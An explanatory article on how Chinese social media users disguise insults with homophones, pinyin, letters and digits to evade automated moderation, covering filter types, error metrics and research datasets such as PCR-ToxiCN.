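# Disguised toxic words on Chinese social media: how altered characters get past automated moderation

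## Chinese characters and the automated filters that read them

A disguised toxic word is an abusive word written with substitute characters or symbols so that an automated filter misses it but a human reader still recognizes it. The practice is common on Chinese social media. In *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list homophones (characters that share a pronunciation) among the common ways users veil an attack, along with irony, metaphor and cultural allusion. A mild example is the insult 垃圾 (lājī, "rubbish"), which people often write as 辣鸡 (làjī, "spicy chicken"). The two sound almost the same, but a program that searches a post for the characters 垃圾 will not find them in 辣鸡.

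The reasons lie partly in the way Chinese writing records sound and partly in the way computers store and sort text.

### Characters, syllables and tones

A Chinese character stands for one syllable and usually for one unit of meaning. For example, 鸡 is the syllable jī and means "chicken". Most modern words have two characters. In a few of them, such as 垃圾 ("garbage"), neither character is used much outside the word. More often, each character has its own meaning, which changes in combination with others. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) gives the example of 毛 ("wool") and 片 ("film"), which are harmless separately but together make a word for a pornographic film. A list of forbidden single characters would therefore be of little use, so filters work with strings of characters.

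Mandarin, the standard language of mainland China, distinguishes syllables by tone, the pitch pattern of the voice, as well as by consonants and vowels. Pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, marks the four main tones with accents: lā is high and level, lá rises, lǎ is low and là falls. The second characters of 垃圾 (lājī) and 辣鸡 (làjī) are homophones, while the first characters are near-homophones because they differ only in tone. Many people also type in pinyin without the tone marks and pick characters from a menu, so a writer who enters "laji" can choose either word.

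Many Chinese characters share a pronunciation. *What If Chinese Were Latinized?* (2026) compares Mandarin's roughly 1,300 distinct syllables, counting tones, with the 8,105 characters in the government's table of standard characters, which gives about six characters per syllable. The distribution is uneven, and the dictionary *Cihai* lists 149 characters for yì alone. This causes little trouble in conversation, because a pair of syllables has far fewer possible matches than a single syllable, but it gives someone looking for a substitute character many options.

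Characters are also made of recurring parts called components. In 垃圾 (lājī, "rubbish"), 垃 combines 土 ("earth") on the left with 立 on the right, and 圾 combines 土 with 及. The left-hand component hints at the meaning, since rubbish is a kind of dirt. The right-hand component hints at the sound, though not exactly, since 立 by itself is pronounced lì and 及 is pronounced jí. Many components are also characters in their own right, so writers can alter the look of a word as well as its sound.

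Finally, there are two versions of the script. Mainland China and Singapore use simplified characters, which Beijing introduced in the 1950s and 1960s to reduce the number of strokes, while Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau keep the traditional ones. 垃圾 looks the same in both, but the traditional form of 鸡 is 雞. (The pun does not travel to Taiwan, where people pronounce 垃圾 as lèsè.)

### Codes and tokens

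A computer stores each character as a number. Unicode is the standard that assigns these numbers for nearly all the world's scripts. The table below shows the Unicode entries for the four characters in the example. Its last column gives the bytes (units of storage) used for each character in UTF-8, the usual format for text on the internet. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, as *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes.

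| Character | Pinyin | Unicode number | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 垃 | lā | 22403 | E5 9E 83 |
| 圾 | jī | 22334 | E5 9C BE |
| 辣 | là | 36771 | E8 BE A3 |
| 鸡 | jī | 40481 | E9 B8 A1 |

A character's Unicode number does not record its pronunciation. Unicode orders most Chinese characters by the component under which dictionaries file them, so 垃 and 圾, both filed under 土, are only 69 places apart, but 圾 and 鸡, which sound the same, are more than 18,000 apart. The traditional form of 鸡, 雞, has a different number.

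Before a language model can process a text, a tokenizer must also cut it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, and replace each with an identifying number. Developers usually build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. The program starts from single bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. Frequent words therefore tend to become single tokens, while rare words remain split into several.

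Most Chinese tokens are short. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that the tokenizer of Qwen3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averages 3.84 bytes per token on Chinese Wikipedia, or about one and a quarter characters, and that 64% of the tokens are single characters. 垃圾 is such a common word that many tokenizers probably have a single token for it. 辣鸡 is more likely to be split into 辣 and 鸡, two tokens that appear mostly in writing about food. The split varies by tokenizer.

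Splitting a word into smaller pieces does little harm by itself. *Broken Tokens?* tested Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and smaller model, on questions split into single characters. Its score fell from 77.8 to 74.2 on a Chinese test of general knowledge and from 78.8 to 76.8 on school mathematics. The problem with 辣鸡 is that its characters are different from those in 垃圾. Neither the character codes nor the tokens link the two words, so a model can connect them only through what it picked up about pronunciation or slang during training. Splitting the text more finely does not supply the link either. *One Byte, One Token* converted a Qwen model to work on single bytes, and the model became better at manipulating characters within a text but worse at recalling how a character sounds and how many strokes it has.

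### Three kinds of filter

The simplest automated filter is a keyword filter, which checks each post for strings on a list. If it finds one, it either removes the post or sends it to a human reviewer, a practice that Batke and Edelson describe on Chinese platforms in *Service-Level Censorship*. Some entries trigger the filter only when two terms occur together. The filter compares character codes, so an entry for 垃圾 catches 你真垃圾 ("you're really rubbish") but not 你真辣鸡. The operator can add 辣鸡 to the list, but the filter will then also flag posts that mention 香辣鸡翅 ("spicy chicken wings"), which contains the same two characters side by side.

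A text classifier learns from labeled examples instead of using a word list. People label a large number of posts as toxic or not toxic, and a training program adjusts a model's numerical settings until its output agrees with the labels as often as possible. For a new post, the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the model computes a score from them, such as 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system flags the post if the score exceeds a threshold set by the operator. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless posts. On the video site Bilibili, where comments float across the picture as it plays, an automated system gives each comment a "censor score" from 1 to 10, according to *Understanding Bullet Chat Moderation on Bilibili* (2025). A classifier can flag a hostile sentence that contains no listed word, because the whole sentence affects the score. However,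 it is limited by its training data. If 辣鸡 appeared there only as a food, the word itself will not raise the score.

To moderate with a large language model, the operator writes the rules in ordinary language, adds the post and asks for a verdict. The model generates its answer one token at a time, often with reasons first, and another program extracts the verdict and acts on it. The model's training text is vastly larger than any set of labelled posts and may well include 辣鸡 as an insult. Changing a rule can be as easy as editing a paragraph. But each verdict takes far more computation than a keyword search, which matters on a platform with millions of posts a day.

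Kuaishou, one of China's big short-video platforms, uses a specially trained version of this third kind. *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, KuaiMod, which takes a video's frames, title and user comments and produces a description, an analysis and then a verdict. To train it, the company sampled 50,000 videos, annotators labelled them, and a large model wrote reasons to justify each label. A smaller model, small enough to run on millions of videos a day, was then trained on the labels and reasons, and Kuaishou can update it daily with new violations. In live trials, the rate at which users reported videos fell by 20%. That figure doesn't show how well KuaiMod handles a two-character insult in a comment thread, because the system judges whole videos and uses the comments as evidence.

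Platforms also combine the methods. According to a summary of Bilibili Tech's *Bilibili Personal Attack Content Governance*, the site matches words by exact string, by pinyin and by similarity of shape, and also uses several trained classifiers.

### Human reviewers and what outsiders know

The best outside account of the whole moderation process is over a decade old. For *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts set up their own Chinese social media site. They bought standard forum software and asked the supplier's support staff how to satisfy the government. They also submitted posts to 100 existing sites to see what happened. Some posts appeared at once, and a censor might read and remove them within about a day. The software held others back, typically on a keyword match, until a censor released or deleted them. Two-thirds of the sites held posts automatically,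 but the researchers judged this step largely ineffective, with large numbers of human readers correcting its mistakes afterwards. The supplier recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users.

The order of moderation steps seems to have changed less than the tools. In October 2024 the Chinese-language outlet Mang Mang interviewed an anonymous moderator at the company that runs China's largest search engine, and ChinaFile carries the interview in English. At that company, automatic keyword blocking comes first and removes much that the staff never see. Reviewers check the rest, usually after publication, but beforehand around sensitive dates such as 4 June, the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. When they notice a new evasive spelling, they report it and the company adds it to the automatic filter. Batke and Edelson cite a worker's estimate that frontline reviewers inspect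 more than 10,000 items a day, which would leave less than three seconds for each over an eight-hour shift.

Little else is documented. The moderator in the interview had never seen the policies he was enforcing. Companies compile their own keyword lists, which differ from firm to firm and change over time. In *Censorship Practices of the People's Republic of China*, a study for a commission of the US Congress, Green, Sprott and colleagues (2024) write that they know of no single software platform shared by the government departments that monitor online opinion, and that state secrecy prevents a full quantitative analysis. The sources don't give current thresholds or error rates for the big platforms, or how many posts each stage removes.

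### One apparatus for abuse and politics

Batke and Edelson define censorship as removal that a government demands, formally or informally, with real consequences for a company that refuses, and moderation as removal under the company's own rules. Chinese platforms use the same systems for both. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019) forbid subverting state power and insulting other people in the same list, and require platforms to act immediately against either. By Batke and Edelson's definition, even deleting a personal insult can count as censorship, because the law requires it. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Management of Algorithm Recommendations for Internet Information Services* (2022) also call for "feature databases" to identify illegal and harmful information generally,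 and CMS's *China releases draft law on anti-cyberviolence for public comment* (2026) describes a draft law that would require such databases for online abuse. The moderator in the ChinaFile interview handled politics, violence and pornography, along with advertisements from firms that had no deal with his employer. One of the spellings he reported was 旦炒饭, which replaces the 蛋 of "egg fried rice" with a homophone and alludes to a joke about the death of Mao Zedong's son. This spelling uses the same trick as 辣鸡, and the same tool catches both.

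### Measuring a filter's errors

A filter can fail in two ways. It can pass a toxic post as harmless, which is a miss, or flag a harmless post as toxic, which is a false alarm. Suppose that a filter processes 100 posts, of which 20 are toxic:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts | 12 | 8 (misses) | 20 |
| Harmless posts | 4 (false alarms) | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

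Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are toxic, here 12 of 16, or 75%. Recall is the share of toxic posts that the filter flags, 12 of 20, or 60%. The miss rate is the remainder, 8 of 20, or 40%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless posts that the filter flags, 4 of 80, or 5%. Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

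For this filter, F1 is 0.67. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A filter that flagged every post would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%, and its F1 would be only 0.33. Accuracy, the share of all posts that the filter gets right, is a poorer guide. This filter's accuracy is 88%, but a filter that flagged nothing would still reach 80%.

If the writers of six of the twelve flagged toxic posts switch to disguised words that the filter misses, recall drops from 60% to 30%, precision from 75% to 60%, and F1 to 0.40. The false-alarm rate stays at 5% because the harmless posts are unchanged.

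Precision also depends on how common abuse is. About half the texts are toxic in COLD and ToxiCN, two collections of Chinese posts in the survey by Ren and colleagues. At that rate, the original filter, with its recall of 60% and false-alarm rate of 5%, would have a precision of 92%. If only one post in a hundred were toxic, which may be closer to the rate in an ordinary comment section, the same filter would flag 60 toxic posts and 495 harmless ones in every 10,000, a precision of 11%.

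## What counts as a disguised toxic word

A disguised toxic word is a nonstandard spelling that a writer chooses to get a toxic word past a filter, and that readers can still recognize as the original word. A word is toxic if people use it to insult, threaten or demean a person or group. For example, 辣鸡 ("spicy chicken") is a disguised form of 垃圾 ("rubbish") when the writer chose that spelling to get past a filter.

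Researchers use the broader term algospeak for wording that people change because they expect an algorithm to moderate it, such as "unalive" for "die". Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, define it as a deliberate change to the surface of a message that lets the intended readers still work out the meaning but makes automated moderation less likely to detect it. They assume that the writer knows about the moderation system. Their definition covers any subject and any change of wording, including paraphrase. The change only has to make detection less likely, and the same should hold for disguised words. Bilibili's pinyin matching may well catch 辣鸡, for example, but the writer has still tried to disguise 垃圾.

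Disguised words vary in how many readers can recover them. Fillies and colleagues propose a threshold, the point at which most of the audience loses the meaning, and note that it depends on what knowledge the writer and readers share. To look for this threshold, they used seven methods to alter words in 20 English sentences of Covid-19 misinformation, then asked seven language models to restore the originals. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, restored most respelled words, regardless of how many a sentence contained. It succeeded in only 40% of cases when a code word replaced the original, even with a single substitution. Models are a poor substitute for human readers here, because disguised words work by being easier for people to read than for programs. But people probably also find respelled words easier to recover than code words, because a respelled word keeps part of the original's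 sound or shape.

Some writers disguise their text so heavily that readers struggle to understand it. For *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) collected coded Chinese reviews from Google Maps, in which customers often hid complaints inside harmless-looking text. One reviewer, writing partly in emoji, wrote a string that reads "elephant human apply one sheep get ginger". Spoken aloud, it sounds like a sentence comparing the ginger to ginseng. Even the annotators, who are native speakers, found it hard to decode. The target of an insult written that way would probably not understand it.

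### Unusual spellings that hide nothing

Some spellings get past a filter by accident, and typos are the simplest case. Internet Monitor's *The Chinese Language as a Weapon* points out that many characters look so alike that native speakers often mix them up in writing. Typing by sound also produces errors. A hurried user might enter 拉圾 instead of 垃圾, because 拉 ("pull") is an exact homophone of 垃. A filter with an entry for 垃圾 will miss the typo, though any reader will understand it. A single post rarely shows whether the misspelling was deliberate, but a typo is much less likely if the user first posted 垃圾, saw the post vanish and tried again with 拉圾.

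Traditional characters are harder to classify because the correct spelling depends on the writer's standard. The insult 废物 (fèiwù, "good-for-nothing") is written 廢物 in the traditional script. A user from Taiwan or Hong Kong who writes 廢物 on a mainland platform is spelling the word correctly by their own standard, so the word is not disguised, even if the platform's list has only the simplified form. If someone wrote a whole comment in simplified characters and switched to traditional ones only for the insult, that would look like a disguise.

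Wan and colleagues faced a similar question with dialect. They first considered 里格楞 a possible code, then identified it as a Beijing expression for pulling strings. It puzzles outsiders, but the writer has not encoded anything. The two annotators agreed almost perfectly on which reviews contained coded language, and their main recurring disagreement was over whether a term was dialect or code. But they had similar training and were inferring intent from the text, so they could agree and still be wrong about what the reviewers meant.

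Sometimes the platform itself alters the word. *Getting Mouthy* (Zhang, 2022) describes platforms that replaced sensitive characters with an empty box, which looks like the character 口 (kǒu, "mouth"). The name of the ancient warlord Cao Cao (曹操) became 曹口 because 操 can also be a swear word. Users then began typing 口 themselves, some to avoid the censors and some for comic effect. A reader who sees 口 in a phrase can often guess the missing character but can't tell whether the software or the writer replaced it.

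### Slang, and hiding from people

辣鸡 is hard to classify once people use it out of habit. It may never have been purely an evasion, since the pun is funny and easy to type. Wan and colleagues argue that funny, easily recognized codes spread the widest, and that codes conceal less as they spread. In the reviews they studied, 111 of the 184 coded expressions occurred only once. The most common, 滴 (dī, "drip") for the grammatical particle 的 (de), occurred 102 times, and people often write it just to sound cute. Someone who learned 辣鸡 as a jokey way to say "rubbish" isn't hiding anything either, but a filter without an entry for it will still miss the insult.

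In the Google Maps reviews, people also hid their meaning from other people. A bad review can bring social pressure or retaliation, so some customers wrote in codes that other Chinese speakers could understand but machine translation could not decode. One code uses emoji for 辣鸡 ("spicy chicken"), which readers must then convert to the similar-sounding 垃圾 ("rubbish"). Mainland platforms have the same sound-based substitution, but here the main person being kept from understanding may be a restaurant owner. Calling a restaurant rubbish is also not quite the same as calling a person rubbish. Wan and colleagues list moderation tools among the things such codes get past, so a reviewer may have had several audiences in mind.

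### Martian script, the river crab and the grass mud horse

The best-known early examples of disguised writing on the Chinese internet had little to do with abuse between users. The oldest, Martian script (火星文, huǒxīngwén), dates from 2004 or before. According to Quartz's *In China, internet censors are accidentally helping revive an invented language*, it seems to have begun among young people chatting online in Taiwan and spread to the mainland through online games and the messaging service QQ. Its users split and rebuild characters and mix in symbols and other scripts, so that 一个 (yī gè, "one") becomes ①嗰. Teenagers liked its novelty and used it to keep parents and teachers from understanding their messages, not to get past filters.

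People later used Martian script to evade censorship. In July 2017 the sociologist Li Yinhe published a post on the microblog Weibo calling for an end to censorship. More than 60,000 users shared it before it disappeared. Some users reposted it in Martian script. Several of those copies also disappeared, probably because human censors removed them, but Quartz found one still online. Whether a passage in Martian script counts as a disguise therefore depends on who wrote it, when, and for which readers.

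The term 河蟹 (héxiè, "river crab") is a disguised word but not a disguised toxic word, because the political word it replaces, 和谐 (héxié, "harmonious"), insults nobody. *China's Lexicon of Digital Resistance* (Xiao, 2024) dates the term to 2006. China's leader at the time, Hu Jintao, had made a "harmonious society" his slogan, and people whose posts disappeared began to say that they had been "harmonized". Zhang relates that censors then started removing posts containing 和谐, so users wrote 河蟹 to get past the filter. Readers recognize the altered spelling because the two words differ in sound only in the tone of the second syllable. Any insult is in the replacement, since "crab" is also an older term for a bully, as China Digital Times' *River crab* explains.

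People also kept the joke going in conversation, where there was no text filter to evade. Nordin and Richaud (2014), in *Subverting official language and discourse in China*, studied the ironic reuse of official language such as "harmony", both online and among friends talking to each other.

The name of the grass mud horse, 草泥马 (cǎonímǎ), hides an abusive expression, as it sounds almost exactly like an obscenity about the listener's mother. Global Voices' *China* (2009) traces it to early January 2009, when two spoof videos and a post about ten legendary creatures drew attention. In the story, the horse lives in a desert with an equally obscene name and fights off river crabs that threaten its grass. The government was running a campaign against vulgar content at the time and said it had closed 1,911 websites by 10 February. Users originally created the name to get around limits on vulgar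 language, according to China Digital Times' *Grass-mud horse*.

It soon became a symbol of defiance. The New York Times' *A Dirty Pun Tweaks China's Online Censors* (2009) reported that by March a children's song about the animal had drawn nearly 1.4 million views and shops were selling it as a doll. The newspaper cites the film scholar Cui Weiping, who saw making a show of obeying the censor as part of the point. The singer uses no forbidden word, but listeners still recognize the one that is meant.

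Someone who typed 草泥马 ("grass mud horse") at another user in 2009 to get past a vulgarity filter was using a disguised toxic word. The children's song doesn't count, because its makers were mocking censorship and wanted the whole country to get the joke. In a 2015 Weibo post that China Digital Times reproduces, an exasperated user has lost count of the grass mud horses on their mind, which is swearing but not at anyone in particular. All three uses have the same characters, so a list of disguised spellings can only supply candidates, and someone still has to read each post. In PCR-ToxiCN, a research collection of posts with replaced characters, half the posts are harmless.

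Writers may also have more than one motive. For *I know it's sensitive*, Ye and Zhao (2023) interviewed 22 Weibo users and identified eight ways of recoding a word, which they grouped under two strategies, "evading detection" and "expanding interpretability". They also found that some uses had no political purpose and that some recoded words had become slang and memes. A user who picks 草泥马 over a row of asterisks may want both to get the comment published and to make people laugh. It seems reasonable to count the word as disguised if avoiding the filter was one of the reasons for using it.

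### Euphemisms

Some writers avoid filters by using an entirely different word. ChinaFile's *China at the Tipping Point?* gives the example of tianchao ("heavenly dynasty"), which users write for zhengfu ("government"). It gets past word filters and also implies that the government is hardly modern. It neither sounds nor looks like the word it replaces, so readers have to know the usage or guess it from context. Such words are better classed as euphemisms than as disguised words, partly because detecting them requires a different method. A program that compares pronunciations or shapes might connect 辣鸡 with 垃圾, but it can't connect tianchao with zhengfu.

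Euphemisms are common enough to matter on their own. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos from teenagers' feeds on two short-video apps, Kwai and Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok). At least 11.05% had coded terms in their titles, captions or speech, and the terms fell into 13 types.

An ordinary dictionary word can still be a disguise if it sounds like the original. Users adopted 伞兵 (sǎnbīng, "paratrooper"), for example, because it sounds like a coarse insult. Some cases combine sound with a picture. Wan and colleagues found 铁憨憨 (tiě hānhān), a phrase for a silly person, written with the hamburger emoji. 憨 (hān) sounds like the first syllable of 汉堡 (hànbǎo, "hamburger"). This counts as a disguise because readers can still recognize the original word from the sound.

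### What video makers believe about the filter

The writer's aim is the hardest part of the definition to check, because writers rarely know what the filter does. *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) provides the best large-scale evidence. It studies 200,913 Chinese videos that retell the plots of films, collected from 96 YouTube channels. Of these channels, 73 also have accounts on Douyin, where they usually have far more followers. A narrator reads the text aloud while the caption shows it, so creators who alter only the caption can hardly be hiding the word from viewers. In a video about *The Hobbit*, for example, the caption gives 精灵 (jīnglíng, "elf") as 精L.

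To find such cases, Zhao used software to read the on-screen captions. Zhao then tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out words in which Latin letters had replaced Chinese characters and to infer the originals. A term qualified if at least one Chinese character remained (麻y for 麻药, "narcotic"), if it had at least three letters (gwy for 公务员, "civil servant"), or if it gave the pinyin in full (xianyi for 嫌疑, "suspicion"). Zhao checked the model's answers by hand, going back to the full caption or the video when necessary, and ended up with 2,067 altered terms. A few remained ambiguous, such as s人, which could be 杀人 ("kill a person") or 死人 ("dead person").

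About 80% of the channels had altered at least one word, but only 15% of the videos contained an alteration. The table gives Zhao's counts for some of the 15 topics and the total for all 15.

| Topic | Altered | Not altered | Share altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 356,856 | 5.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 105,741 | 4.2% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 167,343 | 3.5% |
| Death | 18,097 | 542,289 | 3.2% |
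| Police | 8,391 | 255,548 | 3.2% |
| Sex | 1,586 | 58,269 | 2.6% |
| "Most", "first" and similar | 10,082 | 554,101 | 1.8% |
| Money | 2,677 | 240,813 | 1.1% |
| All 15 topics | 89,765 | 3,223,910 | 2.7% |

Words that some creators thought risky enough to alter still appeared in their normal spelling about 97% of the time. Either creators disagree about which words are risky, or they don't bother to alter them every time. Zhao found a core set of topics on which more than three-quarters of the channels altered words, and a minority of channels that altered words heavily.

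Zhao also restored the original words in the captions and ran a 5% sample through Cizhua and Check51, two commercial tools that creators use to check a text for risky words before posting it. The most common reason for a warning was uncivil or violent language in Cizhua (21%) and a possible breach of advertising law or a resemblance to past penalty cases in Check51 (33%). Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best", which would explain why even a film narrator who isn't selling anything avoids 第一 ("first").

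But the tools predicted the creators' choices badly. At least one tool flagged 61 of the 171 altered words in the sample (36%), and most of the warnings were for words that creators had not altered. Zhao acknowledges that the companies behind the tools may exaggerate the risks to make their products look useful. Their warnings are probably best treated as another set of guesses about the platforms.

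Money had a surprising effect, or at least a surprising correlation. Zhao expected creators with income at stake to be more cautious. In 498 videos, the narrator broke off to promote a product, and these videos had an alteration rate 1.26 percentage points lower than others, after allowing for the channel, its popularity and the length of the captions. For the 189 most frequently altered terms, the rate was 3.11 points lower. (One sentence in the paper calls this an increase, but the coefficient is negative.)

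Channels altered fewer of the words about weapons (2.4% against 5.8%) and police (1.3% against 3.3%) in videos with advertisements than in ad-free videos they posted on the same day, but more of the superlatives (3.0% against 2.2%). Caution about advertising law would explain the superlatives. Zhao has no explanation for the other differences, and with so few videos, some of the differences could be chance. A channel's first advertisement made no measurable difference to the videos that followed it.

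Douyin disputes that creators need to do any of this. Zhao quotes one of its vice presidents, who called the supposed need to write 米 (mǐ, "rice") for money a rumour and said that the restrictions on wording apply only to e-commerce. Creators have some reason to doubt this. China Media Project's *Don't You Dare Say WeChat* (2022) describes a Douyin livestreamer named Li who says he received a warning for the phrase 秒杀 (miǎoshā, "limited-time offer"), which contains the character for "kill". He switched to the meaningless 秒秒 (miǎomiǎo), then got into trouble again for mentioning 赚钱 (zhuànqián, "making money"). Since both phrases are sales talk, Li's account and Douyin's may both be true. But a film narrator who hears the story could easily conclude that "kill" and "money" are unsafe everywhere.

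Zhao's figures are weak evidence of how often people disguise insults. The study counted only replacements with Latin letters, so it missed 辣鸡, split characters and emoji, and its totals are a lower bound even for these videos. Films about crime and war involve many words for killing, and creators who repost their work on YouTube may differ from those who don't. None of the 15 topics is abuse, although one of the examples used to tune the model, c生 for 畜生 (chùsheng, "beast"), is an insult. Names of political leaders also rarely appear, and Zhao suspects that creators avoid such subjects altogether.

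The study is more useful as evidence of how people decide what to alter. They rely on warnings, rumours, other creators and commercial word lists, and they can be wrong about what the platform blocks. The definition should therefore depend on what the writer believed. A commenter who writes 辣鸡 because they think the platform blocks 垃圾 has disguised the word, even if the platform has never blocked it. Using 辣鸡 as everyday slang doesn't count, even if a filter misses the insult as a result.

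Neither a filter nor an annotator can observe that belief. This hardly matters for building a classifier, since a post that calls someone 辣鸡 is abusive whatever the reason for the spelling. It matters much more if a platform wants to punish evasion as a separate offence, because many people who use such spellings may not be trying to evade moderation.

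## Replacing characters by sound

Writers can disguise a word by replacing its characters with other characters, Latin letters or digits that sound the same or similar. Readers recognize the original by saying the result aloud or in their heads.

### Homophones and near-homophones

The closest substitutes are exact homophones. *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) quotes a comment from the social app Xiaohongshu (RedNote) telling someone that they are like water, because even when boiling they are only 沸物 (fèiwù, "boiling stuff"). This sounds the same as the intended insult, 废物 (fèiwù, "good-for-nothing"). The comment comes from PCR-ToxiCN, the paper's collection of 500 posts, which also has plenty of harmless wordplay. One user writes 我不李姐 (wǒ bù lǐjiě, "I don't Sister Li") for "I don't understand", because 李姐 sounds exactly like 理解 (lǐjiě, "understand").

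Many substitutes change the tone, such as 辣鸡 (làjī, "spicy chicken") for 垃圾 (lājī, "rubbish"). A longer expression can combine tone changes with exact homophones. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 歪瓜裂枣 (wāi guā liè zǎo, literally "crooked melons and cracked dates", an insult about people's looks), which becomes 外挂列早 (wài guà liè zǎo). Only the first two characters change tone.

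Some homophone substitutes are existing expressions, such as 辣鸡, a real food, while others, such as 外挂列早, make no sense as written. In a set of Google Maps reviews, Wan and colleagues found 333 cases of the first kind, such as 炒鸡 (chǎojī, "fried chicken") for 超级 (chāojí, "super"), and 292 of the second, such as 灰常 (huīcháng, "grey" plus "often") for 非常 (fēicháng, "very"). Meaningless strings are safer to put on a keyword list, since an entry for 炒鸡 would also flag recipes.

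A single insult can have many such spellings. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, give seven for 废物:

| Spelling | Pinyin | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 费物 | fèiwù | Exact homophone of 废 |
| 沸物 | fèiwù | Exact homophone of 废 |
| 废勿 | fèiwù | Exact homophone of 物 |
| 废五 | fèiwǔ | Tone of the second syllable |
| 废舞 | fèiwǔ | Tone of the second syllable |
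| 飞舞 | fēiwǔ | Both tones; also a real word, "flutter" |
| 费5 | fèi wǔ | Exact homophone of 废, and a digit for 物 |

The dictionary of substitutes comes from the top suggestions of Google's Chinese input method, so it contains the characters a keyboard readily offers, which may differ from the ones people use in posts.

Other near-homophones follow regional accents. Many speakers in southern China pronounce zh, ch and sh, which standard Mandarin makes with the tongue curled back, like z, c and s. Some do not distinguish n from l, or a final -ng from -n. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cloak!*, allow for five such confusions:

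| Sounds | Example |
|---|---|
| n and l | 男 (nán, "male") and 蓝 (lán, "blue") |
| zh and z | 找 (zhǎo, "look for") and 早 (zǎo, "early") |
| ch and c | 初 (chū, "beginning") and 粗 (cū, "coarse") |
| sh and s | 山 (shān, "mountain") and 三 (sān, "three") |
| -ng and -n | 应 (yīng, "should") and 因 (yīn, "reason") |

The popular joke spelling 蓝瘦 (lánshòu, "blue and thin") for 难受 (nánshòu, "feeling awful") imitates an accent that turns n into l. Writers don't need to have the accent to use it. Many pinyin keyboards have a "fuzzy" setting that treats pairs such as n and l as the same, so characters for both sounds appear in the menu.

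### Letters and digits

Writers can also spell a word in pinyin, as in Yang and colleagues' example of "nie chu" for 孽畜 (nièchù, "vile beast"). Some words are ambiguous without tone marks. For example, "da ren" can be 打人 (dǎrén, "hit someone") or 大人 (dàrén, "grown-up").

Pinyin initials keep only the first letter of each syllable, so 垃圾 becomes "lj". This loses the tones, the vowels and even the h in sh. Yang and colleagues note that "sr" can stand for 杀人 (shārén, "kill a person") or 生日 (shēngrì, "birthday"). It also fits 私人 (sīrén, "private") and 收入 (shōurù, "income"). Some ambiguity is unavoidable because pinyin syllables begin with only 23 different letters, which allows 23 × 23 = 529 two-letter codes for tens of thousands of two-character words. Full pinyin is much more specific, even without tones. According to the language primer *Tones*, Mandarin has about 400 toneless syllables, so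 there are 400 × 400 = 160,000 possible pairs, though many of them match no word.

A filter that blocked "sr" would remove birthday greetings along with threats. The form s人, from Zhao's film captions, is slightly less ambiguous because it keeps one of the characters, which rules out "birthday". Other initials have one common meaning, such as "sb", which stands for a coarse word for an idiot, and an operator can add those to a blocklist with less risk.

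The letters that replace a character can spell an English word instead of pinyin. In PCR-ToxiCN, someone describes a child as 人见人eye, where "eye" replaces the similar-sounding 爱 (ài, "love") in a phrase meaning that everyone who sees the child loves them. Chinese characters can also replace English words. Wan and colleagues found 古德 (gǔdé, "old virtue") used for "good".

Digits can replace characters because readers pronounce them in Mandarin. The harmless 88 (bā bā) stands for 拜拜 (báibái, "bye-bye"), and 3子 (sān zi) for 傻子 (shǎzi, "fool"). There are only ten digits, so the match in sound is often loose. For example, sān and shǎ differ in consonant, ending and tone. A filter can hardly block the digit 3 by itself, since most people who type it mean the number.

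Some expressions combine these methods. In 费5, 费 replaces 废 and the digit 5 replaces 物. In a harmless post in PCR-ToxiCN, a user asks for 1个鸡会 (yī gè jīhuì, "one chicken meeting"), meaning 一个机会 ("a chance"). The digit 1 replaces 一 ("one"), and 鸡 ("chicken") replaces its exact homophone 机.

### Two classifications

Guo and colleagues sort disguised words by what appears on the screen. Their four classes are character, alphabet, numerical and mixed replacement. The table gives the number of posts in PCR-ToxiCN for each:

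| Class | What replaces the original character | Harmless example | Offensive posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Another Chinese character | 李姐 for 理解 | 169 | 183 |
| Alphabet | Latin letters | eye for 爱 | 50 | 37 |
| Numerical | Digits | 88 for 拜拜 | 13 | 19 |
| Mixed | At least two of the above | 1个鸡会 for 一个机会 | 18 | 11 |

A separate label shows how close the substitute is in sound to the original. A substitute is a near-homophone if its tone, a consonant or a vowel differs, and 370 of the 500 posts fall into this group. They include 211 of the 250 offensive posts, but only 159 of the 250 harmless ones. This definition raises the number of near-homophones, because a difference in tone alone is enough.

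Yang and colleagues divide phonetic replacements into three types, which are full pinyin, pinyin initials and homophones. Their scheme agrees with that of Guo and colleagues on 沸物, which Guo and colleagues call a character replacement and Yang and colleagues call a homophone. Guo and colleagues class both "nie chu" and "sb" as alphabet replacements, but Yang and colleagues would put "nie chu" under full pinyin and "sb" under initials. Guo and colleagues also class "eye" for 爱 as an alphabet replacement, although it is neither pinyin nor an initial. Yang and colleagues have no type for digits or mixtures, so 88 and 费5 have no obvious place in their scheme. They put emoji that stand for a sound under meaning, while Guo and colleagues have no class for emoji.

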